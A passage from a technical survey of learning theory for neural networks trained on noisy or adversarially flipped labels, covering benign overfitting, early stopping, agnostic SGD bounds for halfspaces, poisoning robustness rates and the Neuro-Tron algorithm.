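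The theorem is stricter than a majority vote, since it allows at most two wrong labels in a cluster of ten. The adversary can exceed that limit in 16 clusters. Random flips exceed it in about one cluster on average, and in at least one cluster in roughly two draws out of three. In those draws the theorem doesn't apply, even though the majority label is almost certainly correct in every cluster.

Larger clusters solve this problem for random flips but not for flips chosen by an adversary. With 100 inputs per cluster and 5% of labels flipped at random, a cluster almost never has more than 25 wrong labels. An adversary who can flip the same 5%, now 500 labels, can still make most labels wrong in nine of the 100 clusters by flipping 51 in each. As the clusters grow, the share of clusters the adversary can corrupt this way approaches 10%, twice the share of flipped labels.

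### Experiments with random labels

The published experiments use random errors, so they test the favourable case. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 MNIST digits, after replacing a share of the labels with random ones. After 200 passes over the data, the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and its test accuracy fell. With early stopping, test accuracy stayed high, and the network's predictions on the training images matched the original labels almost 100% of the time, even with half the labels replaced.

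Replacing 50% of the labels with random digits left about 55% of them correct, because a random digit is correct one time in ten. Each wrong digit made up only about 5% of the labels in a class. An adversary who changed half the labels could instead have changed every label in five of the ten classes, for example by labeling every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3.

Li and colleagues also generated data like those in their theorem, with 400 inputs in 20 dimensions, grouped in two clusters of radius 0.5 and labelled 0 or 1. They replaced 30% of the labels at random, which made about 15% wrong. This is slightly above the theorem's limit of 12.5% for these labels, and the clusters are much wider than the theorem allows. A network with 1,000 hidden units still classified the data well within the first few iterations. At iteration 80, the losses on correctly and wrongly labelled examples were clearly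 separated. By iteration 4,500 these losses overlapped, because the network had fitted the wrong labels too.

An experiment on real images tested the proof's assumption that a few shared directions dominate the network's gradients. For 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, the matrix of gradients of a network with 270,000 weights had only 10 to 20 singular values larger than a tenth of the largest.

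A more recent experiment suggests that early stopping is not always needed. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 2,800 images of each from CIFAR-10. They added 1,400 images of cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Since nothing in a car's image predicts its label, the network can only memorize it. During training, they tracked the error on new cats and dogs and the error on the memorized cars.

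In small or shallow networks, and in models with fixed features, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as they memorized the cars. The error did not rise in the larger and deeper networks, which made their best predictions after they had fitted every random label. The same pattern appeared with a different loss and training schedule, and when randomly labeled cats and dogs replaced the cars.

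Size alone can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues' MNIST network had almost 100 weights per training image, about as many as the largest networks in the newer experiment, and its accuracy still fell with long training. But it had fewer layers than many modern networks, and up to half of its labels were random, compared with a fifth in the newer experiment. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová cite two theoretical analyses of shallow networks from 2025, both of which found that fitting noisy labels eventually makes predictions worse.

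### Why a kernel can fit noise and still predict well

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved a simpler case exactly, though they can't yet explain what happens in deep networks. The inputs are random points on a sphere, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension. A fraction ε of the labels are chosen uniformly at random, and the rest follow a linear rule, sign(w*·x). The learner is a fixed kernel trained by gradient flow, like a very wide network.

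In this setting, random inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the kernel matrix is approximately the sum of a linear kernel and a multiple of the identity matrix. The linear part connects different inputs, which lets the network learn the shared rule. The identity part connects each training input only to itself, which lets the network fit a random label on one example without affecting predictions elsewhere.

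Only the linear part of this kernel affects predictions on new inputs, so fitting all the labels exactly gives the same predictions on those inputs as linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The size of the penalty is b, the ratio of the private part to the linear part. A kernel that interpolates can therefore be regularized without early stopping.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that training all the way to interpolation is best for a given kernel exactly when

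b ≥ π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

If b is below the threshold, the error on new inputs reaches its minimum earlier and then rises. If b equals the threshold, the interpolating predictor is better than the predictor from any other kernel of this type, whenever training on that kernel stops. The threshold is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 5.3 when half are.

This formula applies to the kernel of the very wide ReLU network from the previous section, which is u·(π − arccos u)/(2π) as a function of u = cos φ. The linear part is the slope at u = 0, which is ¼. The kernel's value at u = 1 is ½, which leaves ¼ for the private part. So b = 1, and for these inputs early stopping helps only if more than about 11% of the labels are random. Even then the gain may be small. For one kernel that needs early stopping at high noise, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report gains of a few tenths of a percentage point.

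The formula doesn't cover errors chosen by an adversary. The private components can fit any label, but the linear part also responds to the labels, and an adversary can change its direction. Suppose there is plenty of data with Gaussian inputs, and the learner estimates w* by averaging the inputs multiplied by their labels. If 5% of the labels flip at random, the average shrinks but keeps its direction. An adversary who can flip 5% of the labels can instead pick an irrelevant direction u and flip the labels of the examples for which y·(u·x) is largest. This turns the estimate by about 16°, so it misclassifies about 9% of new inputs.

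### Benign overfitting in high dimensions

Benign overfitting means that a model fits all its training labels, including wrong ones, and still predicts well on new data. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) gave the first proof of this that goes beyond the kernel approximation for a neural network trained by gradient descent.

In their data model, each example has a correct label of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its input is

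x = (correct label)·μ + z.

The vector μ is fixed and points from one class towards the other. The vector z is random noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction, like a standard Gaussian. The training set has n examples in d dimensions. We need d to be at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖² and n²·log n, and ‖μ‖² to be at least of order log n.

An adversary may then corrupt labels with a probability that depends on the input in any way, as long as the average probability is at most η. The adversary must fix these probabilities before the sample is drawn, and η must be below a small constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The shallow network can have any number of hidden units and uses a smooth version of the leaky ReLU. Gradient descent trains its inner weights on the logistic loss.

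With high probability, training then fits every label, right or wrong, and the probability of disagreeing with a newly drawn label is at most

η + 2·exp(−c·n‖μ‖⁴/d),

where c is a positive constant. The η is there because an adversary also corrupts the new labels. Measured against the correct labels, only the exponential term remains, so the trained network can be almost perfect although it has memorized wrong labels.

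The first step of gradient descent on a linear classifier shows where these conditions come from. Starting from zero, the weights move along the average of y_i·x_i over the training set. Let n = 1,000, d = 10 million, ‖μ‖² = 1,000 and η = 5%, with Gaussian noise. The average is then 0.9·μ plus the average of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

1. On a mislabelled training example, the part along μ contributes −900, which favours the correct label. But the example's own noise vector is also part of the average. It contributes ‖z‖²/n, or about 10,000, in favour of the wrong label. The total is about +9,100, so the classifier fits the wrong label.
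2. On a new example, the part along μ contributes +900 in favour of the correct label. The training noise is almost perpendicular to the new example's noise and contributes only about ±100 in total. The classifier is almost always right.

The example's own noise outweighs the signal when d/n is larger than ‖μ‖², which gives the condition d > n‖μ‖². The signal outweighs the noise on new examples when ‖μ‖² is much larger than √(d/n), or equivalently when n‖μ‖⁴/d, the quantity in the exponent, is large. The condition d > n²·log n ensures that the small overlaps between one training input and all the others can't add up to more than that input's squared length, even in the worst case.

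At each training step, the logistic loss gives every example a weight, which is largest for the examples the network gets most wrong. When a nonlinear network is trained for many steps, a few mislabelled examples could pull it away from μ if their weights became far larger than the others'. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett prove that the largest weight never exceeds the smallest by more than a constant factor. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, an example with a large weight mostly changes the network's output on itself, so its loss quickly falls back towards the others'. Because the weights can still differ by this constant factor, η must be small enough that the correctly labelled examples have more total weight even if each mislabelled one weighs several times as much as a correct one.

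### Why the adversary has so little effect here

The attack that turned the linear rule by 16° barely turns the classifier on these data. Flipping the 5% of labels that most favour some direction u perpendicular to μ shifts the average by about 0.2 along u. The average's component along μ has length 28, so the classifier turns by less than half a degree. The two classes are so far apart that a small tilt changes almost no predictions, whereas many inputs in the earlier example lay close to the boundary between the classes.

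Seeing the sample first wouldn't help the adversary much either. In 10 million dimensions, the 1,000 noise vectors are so close to perpendicular that their average has a length of about 100 whichever labels the adversary flips, and a new input is independent of all of them. The proof for the network relies on the inputs being nearly perpendicular and on a limit on the number of wrong labels, but not on which examples have them. It therefore appears to extend to an adversary who picks the wrong labels after seeing the training set, although the theorem doesn't state this.

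In terms of the cluster example, these data have only two clusters, each holding half of the examples, so an adversary who corrupts 5% of the labels can't come close to a majority in either. The theorem gives no guarantee for a class made up of many small, separate groups, because such data don't fit its model.

The dimension condition is the main limitation. With 1,000 examples, n²·log n is about 7 million, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Colour images from CIFAR-10 have 3,072 dimensions, so the condition would fail with as few as 31 images, even if the constant were 1. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett leave open whether networks can overfit benignly when there are more examples than input dimensions. They cite results showing that, for one-dimensional inputs, interpolation methods that rely on nearby training points can't reach the best possible error.

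### Later results on benign and harmful overfitting

Later work has changed the method of proof more than it has relaxed this requirement. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that gradient flow on the logistic loss tends towards weights that satisfy the conditions for a maximum margin, roughly the largest possible distance between the data and the decision boundary. It shows that in several settings these conditions alone imply benign overfitting in shallow leaky ReLU networks, so the proof no longer has to follow every training step.

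*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) covers linear classifiers whose boundary need not pass through the origin. With noisy labels, the total variance of the inputs must exceed a further threshold, which grows faster than n^1.5. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results on benign overfitting in networks still require the dimension to be well above the number of data points, and studies data of fixed dimension instead.

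High dimension isn't always enough to make fitting the training set harmless. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, study inputs made of two parts, a signal ±μ that reveals the class and a block of Gaussian noise. The signal is weak, the dimension is at least of order n², and all labels are correct. A shallow network with squared ReLU neurons still fits the training set by memorizing the noise blocks, and its error on new data is at least 24%.

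With this activation, a neuron's response to a direction grows at a rate proportional to the response's current size. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each direction, the constant of proportionality is of order ‖μ‖² for the signal, which all examples share, and σ²d/n for each noise block. When the signal is weak, the responses to the noise blocks grow faster, so the network fits every example and the gradient almost vanishes before the network can learn the signal.

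The remedy is to flip a small random share of the labels, drawn afresh at every step. A memorized example then incurs a large loss whenever its label flips, which keeps the memorized part from growing beyond a fixed level. The signal keeps growing because all examples share it. The training loss never gets close to zero, but the error on new data falls to at most 2·exp(−C·d/n²) for some constant C. Fresh random flips can therefore help a network that would otherwise memorize, whereas a fixed set of wrong labels has no such effect because the network can memorize those labels.

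### Picking an interpolating network at random

In all of these results, good predictions depend partly on which weights gradient descent finds. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removes this dependence by choosing uniformly at random among all settings of a large ReLU network's weights that fit the training labels, with each weight between −M and M. Nobody could do this in practice, but this choice shows how much of the network's success is due to its architecture.

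Their bound compares a large network with a small one:

- W and D are the width and depth (the number of hidden layers) of the large network that fits the data.
- w and d are the width and depth of a small network that computes the correct function to within half of a chosen tolerance τ. Here d is a depth and not the input dimension.
- n is the number of training examples. An adversary sees all the inputs and then shifts up to m of the labels, each by at most a fixed amount Γ.

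The random network has to match all n labels to within τ, including the shifted ones. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which it misses the correct value by more than τ is at most of order

W(wD + m)d/n,

up to logarithmic factors. With correct labels, m is zero and the bound is wdWD/n. The network is therefore not penalized for its full number of weights, which grows with W²D.

The proof compares two volumes in the space of all weights. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of new inputs is unlikely to fit the roughly n − m labels that are still correct. The probability scales as e^(−t(n−m)) times the number of ways the adversary could choose the m labels. Bad interpolating networks therefore occupy very little volume.

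Good networks occupy much more volume. Madhow and Wang start with the small network that computes the correct function and add neurons that produce a narrow spike at each corrupted label. Spreading the spikes evenly over the D layers takes about m/D extra neurons per layer. The combined network fits all the labels and is still correct almost everywhere. It can be embedded in the large network in many ways, because most of the remaining neurons can be switched off, and their outgoing weights can then take any value. Only about W(wD + m) weights are confined to narrow ranges. Each of these reduces the volume by a factor whose logarithm is about d, so good networks occupy more volume than bad ones once t·n exceeds W(wD + m)d.

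The size of the shifts hardly matters, unlike in least-squares regression, where a single large error can move the weights arbitrarily far. A taller spike is still narrow, so Γ enters the bound only through logarithms, provided that M is large enough to allow such spikes.

The number of shifts matters much more. For a large network with W = 100 and D = 20, a small one with w = 5 and d = 2, and a million examples, the bound without constants and logarithms is 0.02 with correct labels and 0.22 with 1,000 corrupted ones. Only 0.1% of the labels are corrupted, but each adds Wd/n to the bound, as much as if it spoiled 200 training inputs. If a constant share of the labels is corrupted, the error bound is roughly that share times W. This bound holds only over a range of sample sizes, beyond which the logarithmic factors make it useless.

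The bound is worse for shallow networks. A single hidden layer has to hold all the spikes, so W must be at least of order m. The bound is then at least of order m²/n, so it is informative only if m is well below √n. For a million examples, that means far fewer than 1,000 wrong labels.

Madhow and Wang's theorem doesn't cover trained networks, because gradient descent doesn't sample interpolating weights evenly. A very wide network, for example, ends up near the interpolating weights closest to its starting point, and a theorem about volume can't rule out that those weights are among the rare ones that predict badly. The theorem does show that fitting a few adversarial labels doesn't by itself force a network to predict badly. If a trained network within the theorem's range predicts badly after fitting them, the training algorithm must have reached an unusual solution.

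## Stochastic gradient descent on separable data with flipped labels

Online SGD uses each training example only once, so a wrong label can push the weights in the wrong direction only once. In a 2021 paper, Frei and colleagues proved a guarantee for shallow networks of any width trained this way from any starting weights. It bounds the network's error on new data in terms of OPT, the error of the best halfspace.

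The network has k leaky ReLU neurons with fixed outer weights of ±1/√k, and SGD trains the inner weights on the logistic loss. Let v be the unit vector whose halfspace, sign(v·x), makes the fewest errors on the corrupted data. A label is wrong if it differs from sign(v·x). These errors are adversarial label noise, which the adversary chooses before seeing the samples.

### The soft margin

A correctly labelled example reveals little about v if it lies close to the boundary. The soft margin function gives the share of inputs within distance γ of the boundary:

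φ(γ) = P(|v·x| ≤ γ).

If every input lies farther than γ\* from the boundary, the data have a hard margin, and φ(γ\*) = 0. If the inputs are isotropic (mean zero and variance 1 in every direction) and log-concave (the logarithm of their density is concave), then φ(γ) ≤ 2γ. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy both conditions, with φ(0.1) ≈ 0.08.

The theorem also requires light tails: for some constant C, the probability that an input extends at least t in any given direction is at most e^(−t/C). The step size s may be at most 1/E‖x‖². Then, for every γ between 0 and 1, SGD reaches a network whose expected error is at most

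(4/α)·[φ(γ) + OPT + (C/γ)·OPT·(1 + log(1/OPT))],

where α is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs. SGD itself doesn't use γ, so you can pick the value that gives the smallest bound. The number of steps is of order 1/(s·γ²·(φ(γ) + OPT)²), and more if the starting weights are large. Neither the error bound nor the number of steps depends on the width k.

### Why a large error cannot last

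The proof follows the overlap between the network's weights and the best halfspace,

H = (1/√k)·Σ sign(a_j)·(w_j·v).

For an example (x, y), let g = 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))), the steepness of the logistic loss there. It lies between 0 and 1 and is at least ½ whenever the prediction is wrong, so the error is at most twice the average of g. One SGD step changes H by

s·g·q·y·(v·x),

where q is the average slope of the neurons at x, a number between α and 1. The effect depends on the example:

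- If the label is correct and x is at least γ from the boundary, H rises by at least s·g·α·γ.
- If the label is correct and x is closer than γ, H doesn't fall.
- If the label is wrong, H falls by at most s·|v·x|.

Let ḡ be the average of g over the data distribution. On average, a step then raises H by at least sγ(αḡ − ξ), where

ξ = φ(γ) + OPT + (1/γ)·E[|v·x|·1{wrong label}].

As long as ḡ is above 2ξ/α, H rises by more than sγξ per step, so if the weights start near zero, H exceeds sγξT after T steps.

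The weights as a whole grow more slowly. Each step changes their squared length ‖W‖² by 2s·g·y·f(x) plus the squared length of the step. The first term is below 2s because g is tiny whenever y·f(x) is large, and the limit on the step size keeps the second term below s on average. After T steps, ‖W‖ is therefore at most about √(3sT). Because H can never exceed ‖W‖, a large error can last only while sγξT ≤ √(3sT), or at most 3/(sγ²ξ²) steps. By then ḡ must have fallen to 2ξ/α at least once, and at that point the error is at most 4ξ/α.

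The theorem guarantees that a good step exists but doesn't identify it. The same inequalities also bound the average of ḡ over the whole run, so a step picked at random satisfies the same bound in expectation.

Wrong labels slow the growth of H most when their inputs are far from the boundary. With Gaussian inputs and 1% wrong labels, the expectation in ξ is 0.008 if the flips are random and 0.029 if the adversary flips the labels of the 1% of inputs farthest from the boundary, which is still small because the Gaussian has light tails.

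### What the bound gives at 1% noise

For log-concave isotropic inputs, one term in the bound grows with γ and another shrinks as 1/γ. Setting γ = √OPT balances them and gives an error of order √OPT, up to a logarithmic factor. With a hard margin γ\*, setting γ = γ\* removes the soft-margin term and leaves an error of order OPT/γ\*, again up to a logarithmic factor.

At OPT = 1%, √OPT is 10%, and OPT/γ\* is 2% for a margin of 0.5. These figures omit constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal. For Gaussian inputs and worst-case label flips, the smallest possible ξ at OPT = 1% is about 0.31, so the bound 4ξ/α is above 1 and uninformative even with α = 1. With α = 0.1, the bound falls below 50%, the error of random guessing, only when about one label in 100,000 or fewer is wrong. The theorem shows how the error scales as noise becomes rare, but it doesn't predict the error at realistic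 noise levels.

The experimental results were much better than the bound guarantees. Frei and colleagues drew two-dimensional inputs from two Gaussian clusters centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), removed those within 0.5 of the vertical axis, and labelled the rest by which side of the axis they were on. They then flipped the labels of all inputs within a distance b of the axis and of a random 10% of the others. Increasing b raises OPT. They trained networks with 1,000 neurons and α = 0.1 on 20,000 fresh samples, and chose the best step using separate validation data.

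Up to OPT = 30%, the networks' error was almost exactly OPT, and above 30% it was slightly less than OPT. At OPT = 25%, the decision boundary was nearly the same straight line as the best halfspace's. A rule that followed the flips near the axis would have had an error of only about 8%, but the networks didn't learn it. Changing the learning rate or the size of the starting weights made no real difference, nor did using tanh neurons or passing over the data 100 times.

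Part of the reason is that these networks have no biases. Doubling x doubles f(x), so the prediction is the same along any ray from the origin, but the majority label changes where a ray leaves the flipped band. With biases added and the outer weights also trained, the network came close to the best possible error, but only when the starting weights were large enough. The paper also reports near-optimal accuracy for a network with three hidden layers and no biases. This is hard to explain, because a network without biases makes the same prediction along each ray, whatever its depth.

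### What takes the place of correct labels

The proof assumes that most labels agree with a halfspace and adds four conditions that a proof for correct labels could partly avoid. If the inputs had heavy tails, a few flipped labels far from the boundary could cancel the progress made on all the other examples. If most inputs lay very close to the boundary, correct labels would hardly increase H. The leaky activation ensures that every neuron responds to every input. With ordinary ReLUs, many neurons could be inactive on correctly labelled inputs and active on flipped ones. Accordingly, the bound grows without limit as α goes to zero.

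The fourth condition is the choice of halfspaces as the reference class. In another experiment, Frei and colleagues gave Gaussian inputs the label −1 inside a wedge around the upper vertical axis and +1 elsewhere. No label was corrupted, but with a suitable wedge width, even the best halfspace has an error of 26%. The theorem treats this error like adversarial noise, so even ignoring constants, its error bound is √0.26, or about 0.51, which is no better than guessing. The trained network did far better than the best halfspace because a wedge consists of whole rays from the origin, and a network without biases can represent it.

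The guarantee is vacuous when the best halfspace is no better than guessing. *Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) studies such a case, with four equally large clusters centred at ±μ₁ and ±μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Opposite clusters share a label, +1 for ±μ₁ and −1 for ±μ₂, so any line through the origin misclassifies about half of the data.

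The theorem covers a shallow ReLU network trained by gradient descent on a fixed set of n examples, starting from very small random weights and stopping after 1 + 1/(4s) steps. The labels again carry adversarial noise, at an overall rate η below a small unspecified constant. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the trained network assigns the correct label to every training input, including the mislabelled ones. Its error on new, equally corrupted data is at most η plus a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n), with no square root or constant factor applied to η.

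At the start, a typical neuron has a weak correlation with the cluster centres, of order 1/√d. The first gradient step is large compared with the starting weights and raises this correlation to a constant. In later steps, a neuron that points towards one centre grows longer and stops responding to the opposite cluster. The network ends up close to the rule sign(|μ₁·x| − |μ₂·x|).

Here, strong structure in the inputs replaces the linear reference class. The points in each cluster must typically be much closer to their centre than the centre is to the origin. Each cluster also holds a quarter of the data, so the previous section's attack on small clusters doesn't work here.

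### When the share of wrong labels shrinks with the sample

Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied how much corruption SGD tolerates when training shallow ReLU networks if its error must go to zero as the sample grows. They considered clean-label attacks, in which the adversary sees the whole sample and shifts each input x_i by a vector δ_i without changing its label, and label-flip attacks, in which each label changes sign with probability β.

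The assumption here is a margin in the features of the neural tangent kernel, instead of a halfspace in the inputs. For inputs of length 1, an infinitely wide network must be able to classify all clean data with margin γ_K when each neuron moves by at most a fixed amount from its random start. This allows curved decision boundaries, but the trained network's width k must be at least of order 1/γ_K⁸, up to logarithmic factors.

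The theorems cover three regimes. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the error is measured on clean data and averaged over all SGD steps.

| Regime | Corruption of each example | Total corruption | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shifted inputs | up to γ_K/√d | γ_K²·√n | 1/(γ_K²·√n) |
| B: shifted inputs | up to 1/√(kd) | up to order n | 1/(γ_K²·n) |
| C: flipped labels | flip probability 1/(γ_K·√n) | √n/γ_K flips | 1/(γ_K²·√n) |

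The tolerated number of flips therefore grows only as √n. If we ignore γ_K, it is about 100 among 10,000 labels and 1,000 among a million, so the tolerated fraction of flipped labels falls from 1% to 0.1%.

In Regime C, the adversary also can't choose which labels to flip. The proof averages over random flips. Flipping a label increases the logistic loss by exactly y·f(x), so the expected loss on an example is the clean loss plus β·y·f(x). This extra term grows as the network becomes more confident, so β has to be small. The theorem doesn't cover an adversary who chooses the flips, who could pick the examples with the largest y·f(x).

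The hard-margin result of Frei and colleagues gives a similar rate against a stronger adversary. If OPT is 1/(γ\*·√n), then OPT/γ\* is 1/(γ\*²·√n), the same expression as in regime C, although the two margins measure different things. The √n limit therefore comes mostly from requiring the error to vanish. If a constant share of labels is wrong, their bound still holds but no longer goes to zero.

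A √n budget also appears in the convex problems that Wang and colleagues treat first. When SGD takes T steps with arbitrary gradient errors ζ₁, …, ζ_T, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most order 1/√T + (‖ζ₁‖ + … + ‖ζ_T‖)/T, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Errors totalling √T thus add no more to the bound than ordinary sampling error does. When they attacked linear classifiers trained on up to 60,000 MNIST digits, the learning curves changed qualitatively at a corruption level of about 250, close to √60,000 ≈ 245.

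For shifted inputs, the proofs also put an upper limit on the width, because their bound on the effect of a shift grows as √(kd). Wang and colleagues say that the same is true for flipped labels, although the width doesn't appear in their stated condition on β. They tested convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose steadily with width on clean data, but under all three kinds of corruption it rose, levelled off and then fell. They don't prove that excessive width causes the fall.

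### Why a convex loss cannot reach a constant factor

*Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) had already proved the same two rates, √OPT and OPT/γ\*, for gradient descent on a linear classifier, so the √OPT rate isn't a consequence of the hidden layer. The paper cites a lower bound of order OPT/γ\* for convex losses on hard-margin data, so that rate can be improved by at most logarithmic factors. Without a hard margin, part of the difficulty comes from the convex loss.

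The logistic loss shows this most simply. For inputs with mean zero, its gradient at w is

E[x/(1 + exp(−w·x))] − ½·E[y·x].

If the input distribution doesn't change under rotations, the first term points along w. The two terms cancel at the minimum, so w points along E[y·x], the average of each input multiplied by its label. The attack in the previous section turns this average by about 16° with 5% flipped labels, so it turns the logistic regression solution by the same angle.

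In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) proved that a single attack works against every loss of the form ℓ(−y·(w·x)), where ℓ is convex, never decreases and isn't constant. A simplified version of their proof uses two-dimensional Gaussian inputs and a true direction w\* of length 1.

1. The adversary picks a radius Z and a direction u perpendicular to w\*. Inside the circle of radius Z, labels stay correct. Outside it, the adversary makes them follow sign(u·x). This flips half of the outer labels, so OPT is half the probability of landing outside the circle.
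2. Let w have length c and make a small angle θ with w\*, on the side towards u. Consider how the inputs at distance r from the origin push w sideways. Along a half-circle where all labels agree, these pushes add up to the difference in loss between its two ends. With D(t) = ℓ(t) − ℓ(−t), inner circles push w back towards w\* in proportion to D(c·r·sin θ), and outer circles push it towards u in proportion to D(c·r·cos θ).
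3. Convexity implies that D(t)/t ≤ 2·D(t′)/t′ whenever t < t′. In other words, D grows at least roughly in proportion to t. Comparing both pushes with the value of D at t = c·Z·cos θ shows that the outer push is stronger whenever tan θ < E[r; r ≥ Z]/(4·E[r; r < Z]), where each expectation counts only inputs in the stated range.
4. No w within that angle can be a minimum of the loss. If w leans away from u, both groups push it towards u, so there is no minimum on that side either.

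For a Gaussian, E[r; r ≥ Z] is about 2·OPT·Z, and Z grows as √log(1/OPT). The minimizer therefore makes an angle of at least order OPT·√log(1/OPT) with w\*, and its error is of the same order. So no constant C bounds the error by C·OPT at all noise levels, even with unlimited data.

However, the factor grows slowly as OPT shrinks. Against this attack, the logistic loss minimizer has an error of about 2.6·OPT at OPT = 1% and 3.2·OPT at OPT = 0.01%. Heavier tails help the adversary because the flipped points can lie farther out. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a lower bound of order OPT·log(1/OPT) for some log-concave inputs, and OPT^(1−1/s) for some distributions whose tails fall off as a power s > 2 of the distance.

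With the logistic loss, an error of order √OPT can be unavoidable. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) constructs a bounded two-dimensional distribution on which the minimizer's error is at least √OPT/(60π). Confident predictions incur a large loss on the wrongly labelled inputs, which keeps the length of the weight vector at order 1/√OPT. Predictions therefore remain uncertain within about √OPT of the boundary. Correctly labelled inputs are unevenly spread in that region and tilt the boundary by an angle of order √OPT. Because the constant is small, the lower bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%.

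Their example relies on abrupt jumps in the input density. Ji and colleagues show that if the density changes gradually with direction, logistic regression reaches an error of order OPT, up to a logarithmic factor. If the density doesn't change gradually, they run SGD on the loss max(0, −y·(w·x)), starting from the logistic solution and staying close to it, which brings the error down to order OPT·log(1/OPT).

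Diakonikolas and colleagues also remove the logarithm by replacing the convex loss with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(y·(w·x)/τ)), and keeping w at length 1. This loss levels off for badly misclassified points, so wrong labels far from the boundary barely affect the gradient. For Gaussian, log-concave and many heavy-tailed inputs, SGD then reaches error at most a constant times OPT, plus ε, from about d/ε⁴ samples.

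The width τ of the sigmoid must be of the same order as OPT. If τ is much smaller, only a thin band around the current boundary affects the gradient, and the adversary can fill that band with wrong labels. If τ is much larger, the guaranteed error grows with τ. Since OPT is unknown, the algorithm tries several values of τ and keeps the classifier with the lowest error on separate samples.

These lower bounds apply to linear classifiers that minimize a convex loss exactly. They don't directly apply to the network theorem, because it concerns some step during training and because a network with α < 1 can also represent curved boundaries. None of these papers shows whether a shallow network trained on the logistic loss can do better than √OPT in general.

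## Recovering weights when labels are shifted by a bounded amount

When labels are real numbers, an adversary can shift them instead of flipping them. *Depth-2 neural networks under a data-poisoning attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Papamarkou, 2023) proves that a simple training rule, Neuro-Tron, still approximately recovers the teacher's weights if no shift exceeds a fixed size. The paper revises the 2020 work that introduced both the rule and this model of corruption. Its theorem covers shallow networks of any width but requires all the neurons to share one weight vector.

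### One filter for all neurons

The network computes

f_w(x) = (1/k)·(σ(w·A₁x) + … + σ(w·A_kx)),

where σ is the ReLU or leaky ReLU. Each A_i is a fixed, known matrix that turns the d input coordinates into r numbers. Training changes only the filter w, a list of r weights.

Simple convolutional networks for images have this form. Each A_i picks out one patch of the image, and the same filter scans every patch. With three pixels and a filter of two weights, the patches are (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃), and the output is

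½·(σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + σ(w₁x₂ + w₂x₃)).

A single neuron is the case with k = 1 and A₁ equal to the identity matrix.

The weights are much easier to recover when the neurons share a filter than in a general two-layer network. Each neuron's patch is fixed in advance, so the student can't match its neurons to the teacher's in the wrong order.

The true labels are the outputs of the network with filter w\*. When the learner asks for the label of x, the adversary can, with probability β(x), shift that label by any ξ with |ξ| ≤ θ.

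### An update without the derivative

At each step, Neuro-Tron draws a fresh batch of inputs, asks for their labels and sets

w ← w + s·M·(average of (y − f_w(x))·x over the batch),

where s is the step size and M is a fixed matrix with r rows and d columns that the learner chooses. Gradient descent would multiply each residual y − f_w(x) by the average of σ′(w·A_ix)·A_ix over the neurons. Neuro-Tron replaces that average with Mx, which doesn't depend on w. For a single neuron with M equal to the identity, each example moves the weights in proportion to (y − σ(w·x))·x, even if the neuron is off.

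Take one ReLU neuron with one weight, w\* = 1, and inputs that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training starts at w = −1.

- Gradient descent learns nothing from x = 1, because the neuron is off there. On x = −1 the neuron outputs 1 and the label is 0, so w rises. With small steps, the push fades as w approaches zero, and w never becomes positive.
- Neuro-Tron learns from both inputs. On x = 1 the residual is +1, and on x = −1 it is −1, so both examples push w up. For any w, the average push is proportional to (1 − w)/2, so w goes to 1.

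Experiments on clean data show a similar difference. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Learning High-Dimensional Single ReLU Neuron* (2023) compares SGD with GLM-Tron, an older rule for training a single neuron that also omits the derivative. On noiseless Bernoulli data with 1,024 dimensions, SGD stalled at a constant error even with the best of seven step sizes, while GLM-Tron's error fell almost to zero.

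### Why symmetric inputs make the update linear

The leaky ReLU is a linear part plus a multiple of the absolute value:

σ(z) = ((1 + α)/2)·z + ((1 − α)/2)·|z|.

Suppose that x and −x are equally likely. For any vectors a and b, |a·x| is the same at x and −x, while b·x changes sign. The average of |a·x|·(b·x) is therefore zero, which leaves

E[σ(a·x)·(b·x)] = ((1 + α)/2)·E[(a·x)(b·x)].

Goel, Klivans and Meka (2018), in *Learning One Convolutional Layer with Overlapping Patches*, used this identity to analyse Convotron, one of the algorithms that inspired Neuro-Tron. Applied to every patch, it shows that the expected Neuro-Tron update with correct labels is

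s·((1 + α)/2)·MΣĀᵀ·(w\* − w),

where Σ = E[xxᵀ] and Ā is the average of the A_i. The network is nonlinear, but on average the update behaves as it would in linear regression. If M = Ā and the matrix MΣĀᵀ is invertible, small steps bring w closer to w\* on average from any starting point.

For one ReLU neuron with standard Gaussian inputs, the expected update is s·(w\* − w)/2. Soltanolkotabi uses the same average for the first step from zero, and Neuro-Tron extends it to every later step.

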